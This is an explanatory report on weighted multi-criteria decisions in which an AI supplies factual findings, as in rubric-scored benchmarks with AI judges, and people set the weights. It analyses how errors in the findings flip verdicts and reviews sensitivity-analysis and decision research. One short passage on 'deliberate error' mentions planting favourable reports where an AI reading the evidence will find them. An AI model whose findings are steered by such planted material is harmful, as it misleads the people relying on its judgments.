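# How errors in AI-supplied facts change decisions when people set the weights

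## What does it mean for people to set the weights while an AI supplies the facts?

Organisations often choose between options that differ in several respects. A hospital buying equipment cares how well a device works, how safe it is and how much it costs, and the device that works best may also cost the most. A common method for such choices, multi-criteria decision analysis, treats each criterion separately. Someone scores every option on each criterion, someone gives each criterion a weight for its importance, and the option with the best weighted total is chosen.

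The method separates questions of fact from questions of value, so different people can answer each kind. Denver chose a bullet for its police this way in the 1970s. Today a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, often judges the facts, while people decide how much each criterion should count.

A few terms are needed to describe the arrangement exactly. A *finding* is a judgment of fact on one criterion, given either as a number (safety: 70 out of 100) or as a yes or no. A *weight* is the number with which people fix how much a criterion counts. The *supplier* is the person, organisation or AI system that produces the findings. The *score* is what comes out when one multiplies each finding by its weight and adds up the results, and the *verdict* is the decision that follows from the score. With n criteria, findings x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the formula is:

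score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the weights add up to 1, the score stays on the same scale as the findings.

### A hospital chooses a device

Suppose a hospital adopts a new device if it scores at least 70. The hospital weights patient benefit at 0.5, safety at 0.3 and cost at 0.2. An AI reads the evidence and rates two devices from 0 to 100 on each criterion, with cheaper devices rated higher on cost.

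| Criterion | Weight | Finding for A | Weight × finding | Finding for B | Weight × finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 35 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 70 | 21 | 80 | 24 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 65 | 13 |
| **Score** | | | **73** | | **72** |

The hospital can use these scores in two ways. If it has money for every device that is good enough, it compares each score with the threshold of 70, and both devices pass. If it has money for only one, it takes the higher-scoring device, A. The *margin* is the distance between a score and the point at which the decision would change. Against the threshold, A has a margin of 3 points and B a margin of 2. In the ranking, A leads by only 1 point, so a smaller error could change the decision.

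A *flip* is a change in the verdict caused by errors in the findings. Suppose the AI read a trial report too generously and rated A's benefit 80 when it should be 77. A's correct score is then 71.5. A still passes the threshold, but B should have ranked first, so the hospital buys the wrong device even though the weights are exactly as it wrote them. A *pivotal finding* is one whose correction would flip the verdict. A's benefit rating is pivotal for the ranking but not for the threshold.

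### Rubrics and AI judges

This division of labour is now routine in testing language models. When a model writes a research report or answers a medical question, there is usually no single correct text to compare its answer with. Researchers therefore write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually with weights, for scoring the answer. An *AI judge* is a language model that decides whether, or how well, the answer meets each criterion.

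In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the rubric back to educational measurement. By their definition, a rubric's criteria must be explicit, organised, independent of one another and separately verifiable. The finest-grained rubrics break quality down into yes-or-no propositions, so the judge decides only whether each one is true, not to what degree.

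*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that runs the whole procedure. The user enters the criteria and their weights. The software sends the judge a separate request for each criterion, and the judge returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a sentence or two of explanation. The software counts "met" as 1 and "unmet" as 0, multiplies each by its criterion's weight, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one therefore scores 1. A negative weight penalizes something the answer should not contain. In their own experiments, Rao and Callison-Burch mostly drop a criterion from the sum when the judge cannot assess it, which gives each remaining criterion a larger share of the total.

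Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results on questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set. Physicians wrote the criteria for scoring answers and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. An answer earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The team had no clinical training and could not have checked 41,180 criteria by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge whether each summary met them. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, a score that depends on both the physicians' weights and GPT-4.1's reading of each summary.

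Findings can also be numbers, as in the hospital. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), the judge gives each criterion a whole-number mark. In the paper's worked example, two good qualities with weights 10 and 5 receive marks of 4 and 2, for 50 points. A fault with weight −10 receives a mark of 3, which subtracts 30 points. The remaining 20 points, out of a possible 60, give a score of 33.3 out of 100.

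### Who writes the weights

When researchers can afford it, specialists set the weights. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent for AI systems that search the web and write reports. Trained annotators wrote its 4,014 criteria and gave each a weight between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The whole data set took more than 4,500 hours of human work. ResearcherBench, a set of questions about AI research that Rao and Callison-Burch used to try out their software, has 931 criteria written by experienced AI researchers, with weights from 1 for a nice extra to 3 for a core finding.

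*Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) separates the role of people from that of the judge most sharply. The benchmark, from the firm Entendre Finance, tests whether models can reproduce the bookkeeping entries that real organisations made for crypto transactions. Each task has six yes-or-no criteria with fixed weights. In most tasks, the accounting treatment and the main account count for 25% each, while the completeness of the entry counts for 5%. No model influences the criteria or the weights, and a separate program adds up the marks.

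Some weights come from institutions. In an experiment reported in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal examination on eight criteria, with the maximum points for each taken from the examination committee's documents. Weights can also be unwritten. Rao and Callison-Burch had teaching assistants' marks for a set of chemistry exams but not the points per criterion, so they used regression to estimate the weights from those marks.

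In some systems, however, the AI supplies the weights as well as the findings. According to *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), researchers commonly weight all criteria equally because expert weights are costly and hard to scale. The paper's own method has a language model compare criteria in pairs, then calculates weights from its answers. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), an automated generator turns physicians' replies to patients into criteria and assigns them weights between −10 and 10. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts each criterion to an AI judge in six wordings and gives it less weight when the judge's verdicts disagree, so a criterion's weight can differ from one graded answer to the next.

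Cost explains much of the drift. Chen and colleagues report that HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write its criteria, and they consider cost the main limit on rubrics written by human experts.

Benchmarks in this literature use both of the hospital's kinds of verdict, pass/fail and ranking. In *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark, scientists divide ten points among the criteria for each research problem, and an answer passes if the AI judge gives it at least seven. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, the pass mark is 50 points out of 100, as in the state examination. LifeSearch ranks twelve systems by average score.

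Crypto Accounting Bench reports both average scores and the number of tasks passed outright, and a different model leads on each. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash has the highest average score, 77.43%, which is 0.04 points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Kimi K3 is third on average but passes the most tasks outright. The top nine models are within 2.10 points of each other, and Khattab and colleagues say the order among them is not settled.

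### Four kinds of error

*Random error* varies from finding to finding and averages out to zero. If A's true safety rating is 70 and the AI rates it 68 on one reading and 72 on the next, the hospital gets closer to 70 by averaging several readings.

*Systematic error*, or bias, goes in the same direction each time, so averaging doesn't reduce it. In a test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that their judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was too lenient overall, with a bias of +0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

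A judge that gives consistent marks can look more reliable than it is. Before choosing a judge, *LifeSearch* ran several candidates three times each on 402 criteria that human experts had already marked. One set-up of Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same mark all three times on 99.0% of the criteria but agreed with the experts on only 75.62%. Taking the majority of its three marks did not change the agreement rate. A judge may be too strict on some criteria and too generous on others, and asking it again will not remove these errors.

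*Shared error* is error that several findings or judges have in common. If the AI overrates the quality of a clinical trial, and the benefit and safety ratings both draw on that trial, both ratings will be wrong. Shared error also depends on how researchers question the judge. Autorubric sends each criterion in a separate request, partly to avoid a halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. The judge in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* receives all the criteria for a task at once, so that it can see the complete answer when giving each mark.

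*Deliberate error* comes from a supplier that shapes the findings to get a particular verdict. For instance, the maker of device A might run the AI that reads the evidence, or plant favourable reports where the AI will find them.

### Two claims about control

One claim is that whoever sets the weights keeps control of the decision. The weights determine how much safety the hospital will give up for a cheaper device, and the AI has no part in setting them. Crypto Accounting Bench follows this idea by giving its judge "no authority over weights, thresholds, or gates", where gates are further conditions that an entry must satisfy. Weights can determine which answer scores higher even when the findings are right. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one model correctly names the capital of France, while another answers wrongly but adds a heading and a friendly closing line. If all criteria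 count equally, the wrong answer scores higher. A person who gave correctness its due weight would reverse the result.

The rival claim is that influence passes to whoever supplies the facts. The hospital may set its weights once and keep them for years, while the AI supplies new findings for every device. Pan and colleagues give the example of an anxious person who asks for help with a job interview. The AI judge wrongly credits a curt, dismissive reply with an empathetic tone, and that reply beats the warm one that people prefer by four criteria to three. Thresholds can also increase the supplier's influence. An entry in Crypto Accounting Bench passes only with a full score, so it fails if the judge wrongly marks any criterion as failed, whether that criterion is worth 5% or 25%.

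The two sides can agree on the formula and still disagree about the errors. If the errors are small compared with the gap between the options' scores, or cancel out, the weights determine the choice and the hospital gets the device that its own priorities favour. Whoever supplies the facts has more influence over the choice when the errors are large or lean towards one option, and most of all when nobody at the hospital notices them.

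## How large must an error be to change the verdict?

An error in a finding reaches the score only after the formula has multiplied it by the finding's weight. To see the effect, write each finding as its correct value tᵢ plus an error eᵢ, which is positive when the AI rates too high and negative when it rates too low. The score then splits into two sums:

score = (w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) + (w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ)

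The left-hand bracket holds the score that perfect findings would give, and the right-hand bracket holds the error in the score. If only one finding is wrong, the right-hand bracket shrinks to a single product, weight times error. The verdict flips when that product is larger than the margin and has pushed the score across the line. Dividing by the weight gives the condition for a flip:

error in the finding > margin ÷ weight

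Device A scored 73 against a threshold of 70, so its margin is 3 points. Benefit has a weight of 0.5, so the AI can overrate it by up to 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 points without changing the verdict. The AI rated A's benefit at 80, so the hospital has wrongly approved A if the correct rating is below 74. The limit is 10 points for safety and 15 for cost. If the AI overrates all three criteria equally, an error of more than 3 points changes the verdict, because the weights add up to 1. The same division gives the limits for device B and for the ranking of the two.

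| Finding | Weight | A wrongly passes if overrated by more than | B wrongly passes if overrated by more than | A wrongly ranks first if overrated by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| All three equally | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The hospital can also reverse the ranking by changing its weights, even if the facts contain no errors. A scores 10 points higher than B on benefit and 10 points lower on safety, so each 0.01 of weight moved from benefit to safety cuts A's 1-point lead by 0.2 points. The devices tie when 0.05 has moved, and B wins if more moves.

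A yes-or-no finding counts as 1 or 0, so a wrong one moves the score by the criterion's whole weight. A single error flips the verdict whenever that weight is larger than the margin. In FrontierScience, where an answer needs seven points out of ten to pass, an answer that deserves eight fails if the judge wrongly marks a criterion worth more than one point as unmet. With 20 equally weighted criteria, each wrong finding moves the score by 5 points out of 100, so an answer that should pass by 12 points still passes after two errors against it but fails after three.

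A limit means little until it is compared with the errors the AI is likely to make on that criterion. Pan and colleagues point out that AI judges are less reliable on criteria such as tone or helpfulness than on format or length. In the hospital, the AI may take a device's cost from a price list and never be off by 15 points, while a safety rating based on two small trials could easily be off by 10. Safety would then be the more likely cause of a wrong approval, even though benefit has the lower limit.

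### The worst case

The hospital may not know which findings are wrong, but it may know that none is off by more than some amount e. That is enough to limit the error in the score. Each error is at most e in size, so when the weights are positive and add up to 1,

|w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ| ≤ w₁e + … + wₙe = e

The error in the score is a weighted average of the errors in the findings, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them. Comparing two options doubles this limit. If the AI rates everything about A too high by e and everything about B too low by e, the gap between them moves by 2e.

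For the hospital, A is sure to pass as long as no rating is off by more than 3 points. It is sure to rank first only if every rating of both devices is correct to within half a point, and probably no one can read a trial report that precisely.

Errors can move the score further when some weights are negative, as in rubrics that subtract points for faults, because overrating a quality and overlooking a fault both raise the score. The LLM council example in the previous section had weights of 10, 5 and −10 and marks up to 4, for a possible 60 points. If every mark is wrong by one in the answer's favour, the score rises by 25 points, or about 42 out of 100. With only positive weights, the same errors could have moved the score by at most 25 out of 100, because an error of one is a quarter of the marking scale.

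The worst case rarely happens by chance. The hospital compares the two devices using six ratings. If each error is as likely to be high as low, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six favour A is only 1 in 64, and even then most will be smaller than e.

### Random errors and shared errors

Estimating how often errors flip a verdict requires knowing how large they usually are and how strongly they are correlated. Suppose the errors in the AI's ratings are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points, so that about two thirds of the ratings lie within 6 points of the correct value.

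Take independent errors first, where the error on benefit tells us nothing about the error on safety. The useful quantity here is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of independent errors add up. Multiplying an error by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. The variance of the score is therefore

0.5² × 36 + 0.3² × 36 + 0.2² × 36 = 9 + 3.24 + 1.44 = 13.68

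and its standard deviation is the square root, 3.7. The errors have partly cancelled out, so the score is more accurate than any of the ratings behind it. A device that truly deserves 73 falls below 70 when the error in its score is worse than −3. That is 3 ÷ 3.7 = 0.81 standard deviations below zero, and a normal variable falls that low about 21% of the time.

Now suppose the AI makes one mistake that shifts all three ratings equally, perhaps because they rest on the same misread trial. If each rating is off by e, the score is off by 0.5e + 0.3e + 0.2e = e. The errors don't cancel, so the score's standard deviation is 6. The threshold is now only half a standard deviation away, and the same device fails about 31% of the time.

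Most real cases probably lie in between. If σ is the standard deviation of each rating and ρ the correlation between any two errors (0 for independent errors, 1 for fully shared ones), the general formula is

variance of the score = σ² × [S + ρ(1 − S)], where S = w₁² + … + wₙ²

The hospital's weights give S = 0.38. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 5, so a device that should score 73 fails about 27% of the time.

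The difference between independent and shared errors grows with the margin:

| True margin above the threshold | Wrongly fails, independent errors | Wrongly fails, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 43% |
| 3 | 21% | 31% |
| 6 | 5% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 5% |

A device that deserves a score just above the threshold is almost as likely to fail as to pass, whether or not the errors in its facts are independent. If it deserves a score 10 above the threshold, a hospital that wrongly assumes the errors are independent underestimates the risk of a wrong verdict by a factor of about 14.

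Adding criteria reduces the effect of independent errors but not of shared ones. With 20 equally weighted criteria and independent errors, the standard deviation of the score drops to 6 ÷ √20, or 1.3, and a device that deserves 73 fails only about 1% of the time. If the AI makes the same error on all 20, the device still fails 31% of the time. A longer list can even make things worse if several criteria concern the same property. Yang and colleagues give the example of an answer about longer hours that earns credit three times for one recommendation because three criteria overlap. A judge that misreads the recommendation will probably get all three findings wrong, and the score moves by the sum of their weights.

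Errors can lean the same way. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), four AI judges marked the same set of texts, and between 96.9% and 99.5% of each judge's errors were marks below the reference.

An error that all the options share can change which ones pass a threshold without changing their ranking. If the AI adds 10 points to every device's benefit rating, every score rises by 5. A device that should score 66 then scores 71 and wrongly passes, but A still leads B by 1 point. Errors that differ between devices don't cancel out when scores are compared, so they can also change the ranking. If all six ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 6, the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 5.2, and B finishes ahead 42% of the time even though A should lead by 1.

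All these figures start from the device's correct score, but the hospital sees only the AI's 73 and wants to know how likely the correct score is to be below 70. If devices of every quality are about equally common, the probability is again 21% or 31%. If most devices on offer deserve much less than 70, the probability is higher, because a score of 73 more often comes from a weaker device that the AI overrated.

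### The smallest change that reverses a ranking

Decision analysts faced this problem long before language models, since human experts also supply uncertain ratings. They use sensitivity analysis, which measures how a result changes when its inputs change. The simplest version changes one input at a time while holding the others fixed.

Triantaphyllou and Sanchez (1997), in *A sensitivity analysis approach for some deterministic multi-criteria decision-making methods*, worked out the smallest such change, both for weights and for findings. Hyde (2006), in *Uncertainty Analysis Methods For Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, gives their formulas for the weighted sum. For two options A and B and one criterion, they are

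change in the weight = (score of B − score of A) ÷ (finding for B − finding for A)

change in A's finding = (score of A − score of B) ÷ weight

One subtracts the first result from the old weight and the second from A's old finding. In the hospital, the change in benefit's weight is (72 − 73) ÷ (70 − 80) = 0.1, so the devices tie if that weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The weights then add up to 0.9, but rescaling them to add up to 1 changes both scores in the same proportion, so the devices still tie.

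| Criterion | Weight at which A and B tie | Change | A's finding at which they tie | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.5 → 0.4 | 20% | 80 → 78 | 2.5% |
| Safety | 0.3 → 0.4 | 33% | 70 → 66.7 | 4.8% |
| Cost | 0.2 → 0.4 | 100% | 60 → 55 | 8.3% |

The critical criterion is the one whose weight needs the smallest percentage change to alter the verdict, and here it is benefit. A's benefit rating is also the most critical of A's findings. But if the AI's errors are about as large in points on a rating of 20 as on a rating of 80, the number of points is a better measure than the percentage.

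If one device is at least as good as another on every criterion, and better on at least one, no set of positive weights can put the other device first, but a wrong finding still can.

BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, a guide to one popular decision method, uses the choice of a house as its example. The criterion "neighbourhood" has a weight of 18.8%, which would have to fall by 8 percentage points before the second-best house overtook the best. The uncertainty in that weight is less than 1.5 points. The most critical rating is House C's on financing, which would have to rise from 27.9% to 48.3% before C changed places with House B. A buyer could therefore tolerate quite a large error in one of these ratings, at least if the others are correct.

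The other example is a sample problem in which superiors rate six US Coast Guard officers on six criteria, partly to decide who is eligible for promotion. Haddad and Sanders (2018), in *Selection of discrete multiple criteria decision making methods*, ranked the officers by two decision methods and got two different orders. Under one method, a 6.3% cut in the weight of "interpersonal relations" swaps Officers B and C, whose scores agree to three decimal places. Under the other, a 2.0% cut in the weight of "performance of duties" swaps Officers A and B. Yet some of the findings could change by 100% in either direction without altering the original ranking.

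Officer A leads Officer C by 0.0035 under the first method, and "performance of duties" has a weight of 0.296. If A's rating of 0.152 on that criterion were too high by 0.012, or about 8%, correcting it would remove the lead, provided the other ratings stayed the same.

Analysts still use these formulas, mostly for the weights. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) ranks 85 retired coal sites in the United States as places for a fusion plant. For each of the 3,570 pairs of sites, it computes the smallest change in each weight that would reverse their order. The weights came from five fusion experts, who disagreed widely. One expert's answers gave risks and hazards a weight of 0.16, and another's gave 0.31. Some of the findings, such as whether a site has a fault line hazard, are yes-or-no entries scored as 1 or 0. A wrong entry would move a site from one end of that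 scale to the other, and no calculation about weights can detect it.

O'Shea, Deeney and colleagues, including Triantaphyllou, go further in *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model* (2026). They calculate the exact range within which each weight can move before the ranking changes. Earlier analysts had often searched for the ends of this range by trial and error. The new method also covers only the weights.

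### What one-at-a-time analysis misses

*A Practical Procedure for Customizable One-Way Sensitivity Analysis in Additive Value Models* (2011) describes the one-at-a-time method as the most common and most easily understood. In its traditional form, the analyst changes one weight and keeps the others in proportion to each other. The limit for a single weight depends on how the others change. For the hospital, A stays ahead until benefit's weight falls to 0.44 if the other weights stay in proportion, but only until it falls to 0.45 if all the weight taken from benefit goes to safety.

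The greater weakness is that errors rarely come one at a time. In the table of single changes, A's benefit rating has to be 2 points too high before B deserves first place. The method in Hyde's thesis finds the smallest combined change in all the inputs that produces a tie, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the hospital's six ratings, this means A is overrated by 0.66 on benefit, 0.39 on safety and 0.26 on cost, and B is underrated by the same amounts. Together, these errors of less than 0.7 points each erase A's 1-point lead.

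Errors in weights and findings combine in the same way. Suppose the hospital is slightly unsure of its priorities, and 0.025 of the weight on benefit should be on safety. That is half the shift needed to reverse the ranking, and A still leads by 0.5. An error of 1.1 points in A's benefit rating would now reverse it, although the table allows 2. Triantaphyllou and Sanchez's method tests weights and findings separately, so it would not show that the two changes together reverse the ranking.

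Saltelli, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, says that two changes interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Errors in the findings don't interact in the weighted sum, because each adds its own amount to the score, but they do interact in the verdict. Two errors that would each leave the verdict unchanged can flip it together, and an analyst who tests them one at a time will miss this.

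The usual remedy is simulation. A computer applies a random error to every finding, recalculates the scores, and records which option wins. It repeats this thousands of times and calculates the share of runs each option wins. If each of the hospital's six ratings varies at random by up to 10% either way, A wins only about 60% of the runs.

*Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) applies the same method to a real choice among several options, with criteria such as cost, queues and local jobs. The analysts varied some of the scores by up to 10%, 10,000 times, while keeping the weights constant. They then varied all the criteria, and finally the criteria and the weights together. One option was generally stable throughout, but they found it would lose if the weight on cost were larger than the combined weights of local jobs, two measures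 of queueing and customer satisfaction. Knowing this condition is far more useful to the people who set the weights than knowing a percentage, because they can ask themselves whether they care that much about cost.

A simulation that draws each finding's error separately treats the errors as independent. It will then give a 21% risk for a device whose real risk is 31%, and running it a million times will only make the 21% more precise. Saltelli recommends drawing all the inputs from their joint distribution, which includes how they depend on each other. To simulate an AI that misreads a whole trial, the analyst would have to draw the misreading once and apply it to every finding that rests on that trial.

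Saltelli also measures how much of the uncertainty in a result comes from each input. When errors are independent, a criterion's share of the variance in the score is its term in the sum above divided by the total. Benefit contributes 9 of 13.68, or 66%, although its weight is only 50%, because the formula squares the weights. If the AI is twice as inaccurate on safety, with a standard deviation of 12, safety's term rises to 12.96 and its share to 55%, more than benefit's. These shares describe only the spread of the score, and a device that scores far from the threshold can have a large spread without being in danger of a flip.

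Many analysts never vary the findings. Of the ten non-random methods that Hyde describes in detail, seven vary only the weights. The 2020 simulation paper still described the general practice as "just perturbing the weights". This habit made more sense when the weights were the doubtful part and the findings came from measurements. If an AI supplies the findings, a ranking can pass the usual robustness test even though nobody has examined them.

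### Rules other than a weighted sum

The choice of index, the formula that combines the measurements, can matter more than the quality of the data. Saltelli cites a study of whether to burn or dump a city's solid waste, in which the uncertainty in the decision came from the choice of index rather than from the measurements.

One alternative to the weighted sum is to raise each finding to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, apply both rules to the same three options, with weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.25. The first option has findings of 25, 20, 15 and 30, and the second has 10, 30, 20 and 30. The second option beats the first by the weighted sum, 22.0 to 21.5, but the first beats the second by the weighted product, by a factor of 1.007.

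With a product, the effect of an error depends on its proportional size, so the same error in points matters more on a low rating. Rating a device's cost at 50 instead of 60 lowers its score by under 4%, but rating it at 10 instead of 20 lowers the score by 13%. A finding that is wrongly zero makes the whole score zero, however small its weight. In the hospital, A scores 72.6 by this rule and B scores 71.8, so the verdicts are the same as with the sum, but there is less room for error. A wrongly passes if the AI has overrated its benefit by more than 5.5 points, its safety by more than 7.9 or its cost by more than 9.9, compared with 6, 10 and 15 with the sum.

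Another rule gives each option the score of its worst finding. A's minimum is 60 and B's is 65, so B now ranks first and both fail the threshold of 70. Most errors have no effect under this rule. The AI could overrate A's benefit by 20 points without changing the result. But an error in the lowest-scoring finding counts in full, whereas the weighted sum would have multiplied A's cost error by 0.2.

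Using the minimum also turns random error into systematic error. Suppose a device deserves exactly 70 on all three criteria, and the AI's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 6. Its weighted score is right on average, but its lowest rating averages about 65, because the lowest rating is usually one that the AI set too low. With ten criteria, the average is about 61. If passing requires at least 70 on every criterion, the device should just pass, but the chance that all three ratings reach 70 is only one in eight.

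Other methods count which option is ahead on each criterion and ignore by how much. ELECTRE, which Triantaphyllou and colleagues describe, compares options in pairs and, for each option, adds up the weights of the criteria on which it is at least as good as the other. A beats B on benefit, and B beats A on safety and cost, so each has a total of 0.5. If the AI has scored A 4 points too low on cost, the totals don't change. If it has scored A 6 points too low, A is really ahead on cost and should get that criterion's weight of 0.2, which makes the totals 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. ELECTRE then checks how large an option's worst disadvantage is, which can stop it from counting as the better one despite a good total.

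That test works much like a veto, a condition that settles the verdict whatever the score. A hospital might refuse any device that the AI finds unsafe. In Yang and colleagues' example, minor points for a heading and a friendly closing line add up to make a wrong answer win. A veto on factual errors would prevent this.

With a veto on safety, the margin no longer protects a device from a wrong safety finding. In a weighted sum, a criterion's weight limits how much one error can change the score. Cost has a weight of 0.2, so an error on it can take at most 20 points off a device's score. Under the veto, one wrong "unsafe" rejects a device whether it scores 71 or 99, even if the hospital cuts safety's weight to almost nothing.

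The risk of wrongly failing an entry grows with the number of vetoes. In Crypto Accounting Bench, each of the six criteria is a veto. Suppose a judge wrongly marks a met criterion as unmet 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, a perfect entry has a 0.95⁶, or 74%, chance of passing all six criteria and a 26% chance of failing.

When an entry must meet every criterion to pass, shared errors have the opposite effect from the one they have in a weighted sum. If the judge is wrong on all six criteria or on none, the perfect entry fails only 5% of the time. But shared errors make an entry with several faults more likely to pass. Suppose an entry has two faults and the judge overlooks each one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge misses both faults and the entry passes once in 400 cases. If whatever hides one fault also hides the other, the entry passes once in 20.

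## Do the weights or the findings decide the outcome?

Analysts who vary only the weights assume that the weights have a large effect on the result. Psychologists tested this assumption in the 1970s and found that the effect was often small.

### Predictions with random weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared people's predictions with weighted sums of the same facts. In one study, graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten facts, such as test scores, college grades and peer ratings. In another, clinical psychologists used a personality test to predict whether patients would later be diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis.

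Dawes and his colleague Corrigan first put every fact on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test score in the hundreds would not outweigh a grade average below 4. They then added up the facts using three kinds of weights. The best possible weights were those that fitted the actual outcomes most closely. Equal weights counted every fact the same. For random weights, they fixed only the direction, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour, and drew the size of each weight at random 10,000 times.

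The table shows how closely each set of predictions correlated with the actual outcomes (1 is perfect, 0 means no relation).

| What people predicted | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
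| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did at least as well as the average person in all five studies, and equal weights did better still. The weights in the last column set an upper limit, because finding them requires knowing the outcomes. When researchers estimated weights from some cases and tested them on others, equal weights beat the estimated ones in three of the four studies for which Dawes reports the result. He says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per criterion before its weights beat equal ones on new cases.

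Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for this pattern. If one plots the quality of the predictions against the weights, the top of the hill is nearly level, so one can move quite far from the best weights without losing much height. In his example, one person scores options by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. The first thinks Y is twice as important as X, and the second thinks the opposite. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, the two scores still have a correlation of 0.80. (Their covariance is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, each has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, and 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.)

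Dawes argues that experts are much better at choosing and coding facts than at combining them. In a study by Einhorn, doctors coded what they saw in biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the severity of each case. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' own coded observations did. When an AI supplies the findings, people still choose the criteria, but they hand over the coding and keep the weights, which mattered least in these studies.

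### Why equal weights lose so little

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, shows mathematically why small errors in the weights matter little. If a criterion has a variance of 1 and a correct weight of β, using the weight a instead makes every prediction off by (β − a) times the finding, so the unexplained share of the outcome's variance grows by (β − a)². If the correct weight is 0.9, the criterion explains 81% of the variance. Any weight from 0.8 to 1.0 still explains at least 80%, because squaring an error of 0.1 gives only 0.01.

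With k uncorrelated criteria, the total loss in explained variance is the sum of the losses from each criterion. Wainer assumes that each correct weight β is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and he replaces every weight with 0.5. The average loss per criterion, (β − 0.5)², is then 1/48, so the expected total loss is k/48. Wainer printed k/96 because his calculation leaves out the probability density, which is 2 on an interval of width 0.5. The corrected loss is still modest. With three criteria, the correct weights explain about 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights explain about 75%.

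The proof is about predicting an outcome that someone can later measure. The hospital's weights instead represent how much safety it would give up for a cheaper device, and no later measurement can show that they were wrong. The arithmetic still applies to the hospital, because two sets of weights that produce highly correlated scores will mostly favour the same devices, whatever the weights mean.

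### Which bullet should the Denver police use?

The Denver decision mentioned at the start of this report began in 1974, when the police wanted to replace the round-nosed bullets in their handguns, arguing that they did not reliably stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. Supporters claimed it would stop people more effectively, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that it was an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused far worse injuries. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

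Hammond and Adelman, who studied how people make judgments, saw that the two sides were arguing for or against particular bullets without separating what a bullet should achieve from what each bullet does. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the policy makers as unqualified ballistics experts and the ballistics experts as poor policy makers.

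Hammond and Adelman therefore asked the policy makers which properties of a bullet mattered. There were three:

- stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire
- the probability of serious injury
- the probability of harm to bystanders

Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each property. According to the ratings, a bullet could stop people better without injuring them more. Stopping effectiveness depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while injury and harm to bystanders both depended mostly on how deeply the bullet penetrated.

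The policy makers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet they found this way was better than the police's existing bullet on all three properties. It was also less likely to cause injury than the one the department had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Adelman later concluded that policy makers should make judgments of value and technical experts should make judgments of fact.

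Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet on the two criteria, stopping effectiveness and harm. He says any weighting of these criteria would have chosen one of those eight.

The weights did not decide between the old bullet and the new one, because the old bullet was worse on every property and would have lost under any positive weights. They may have mattered in the comparison with the hollow-point bullet. Dawes says only that the chosen bullet was less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point, so a council that cared almost entirely about stopping power might have preferred the hollow-point.

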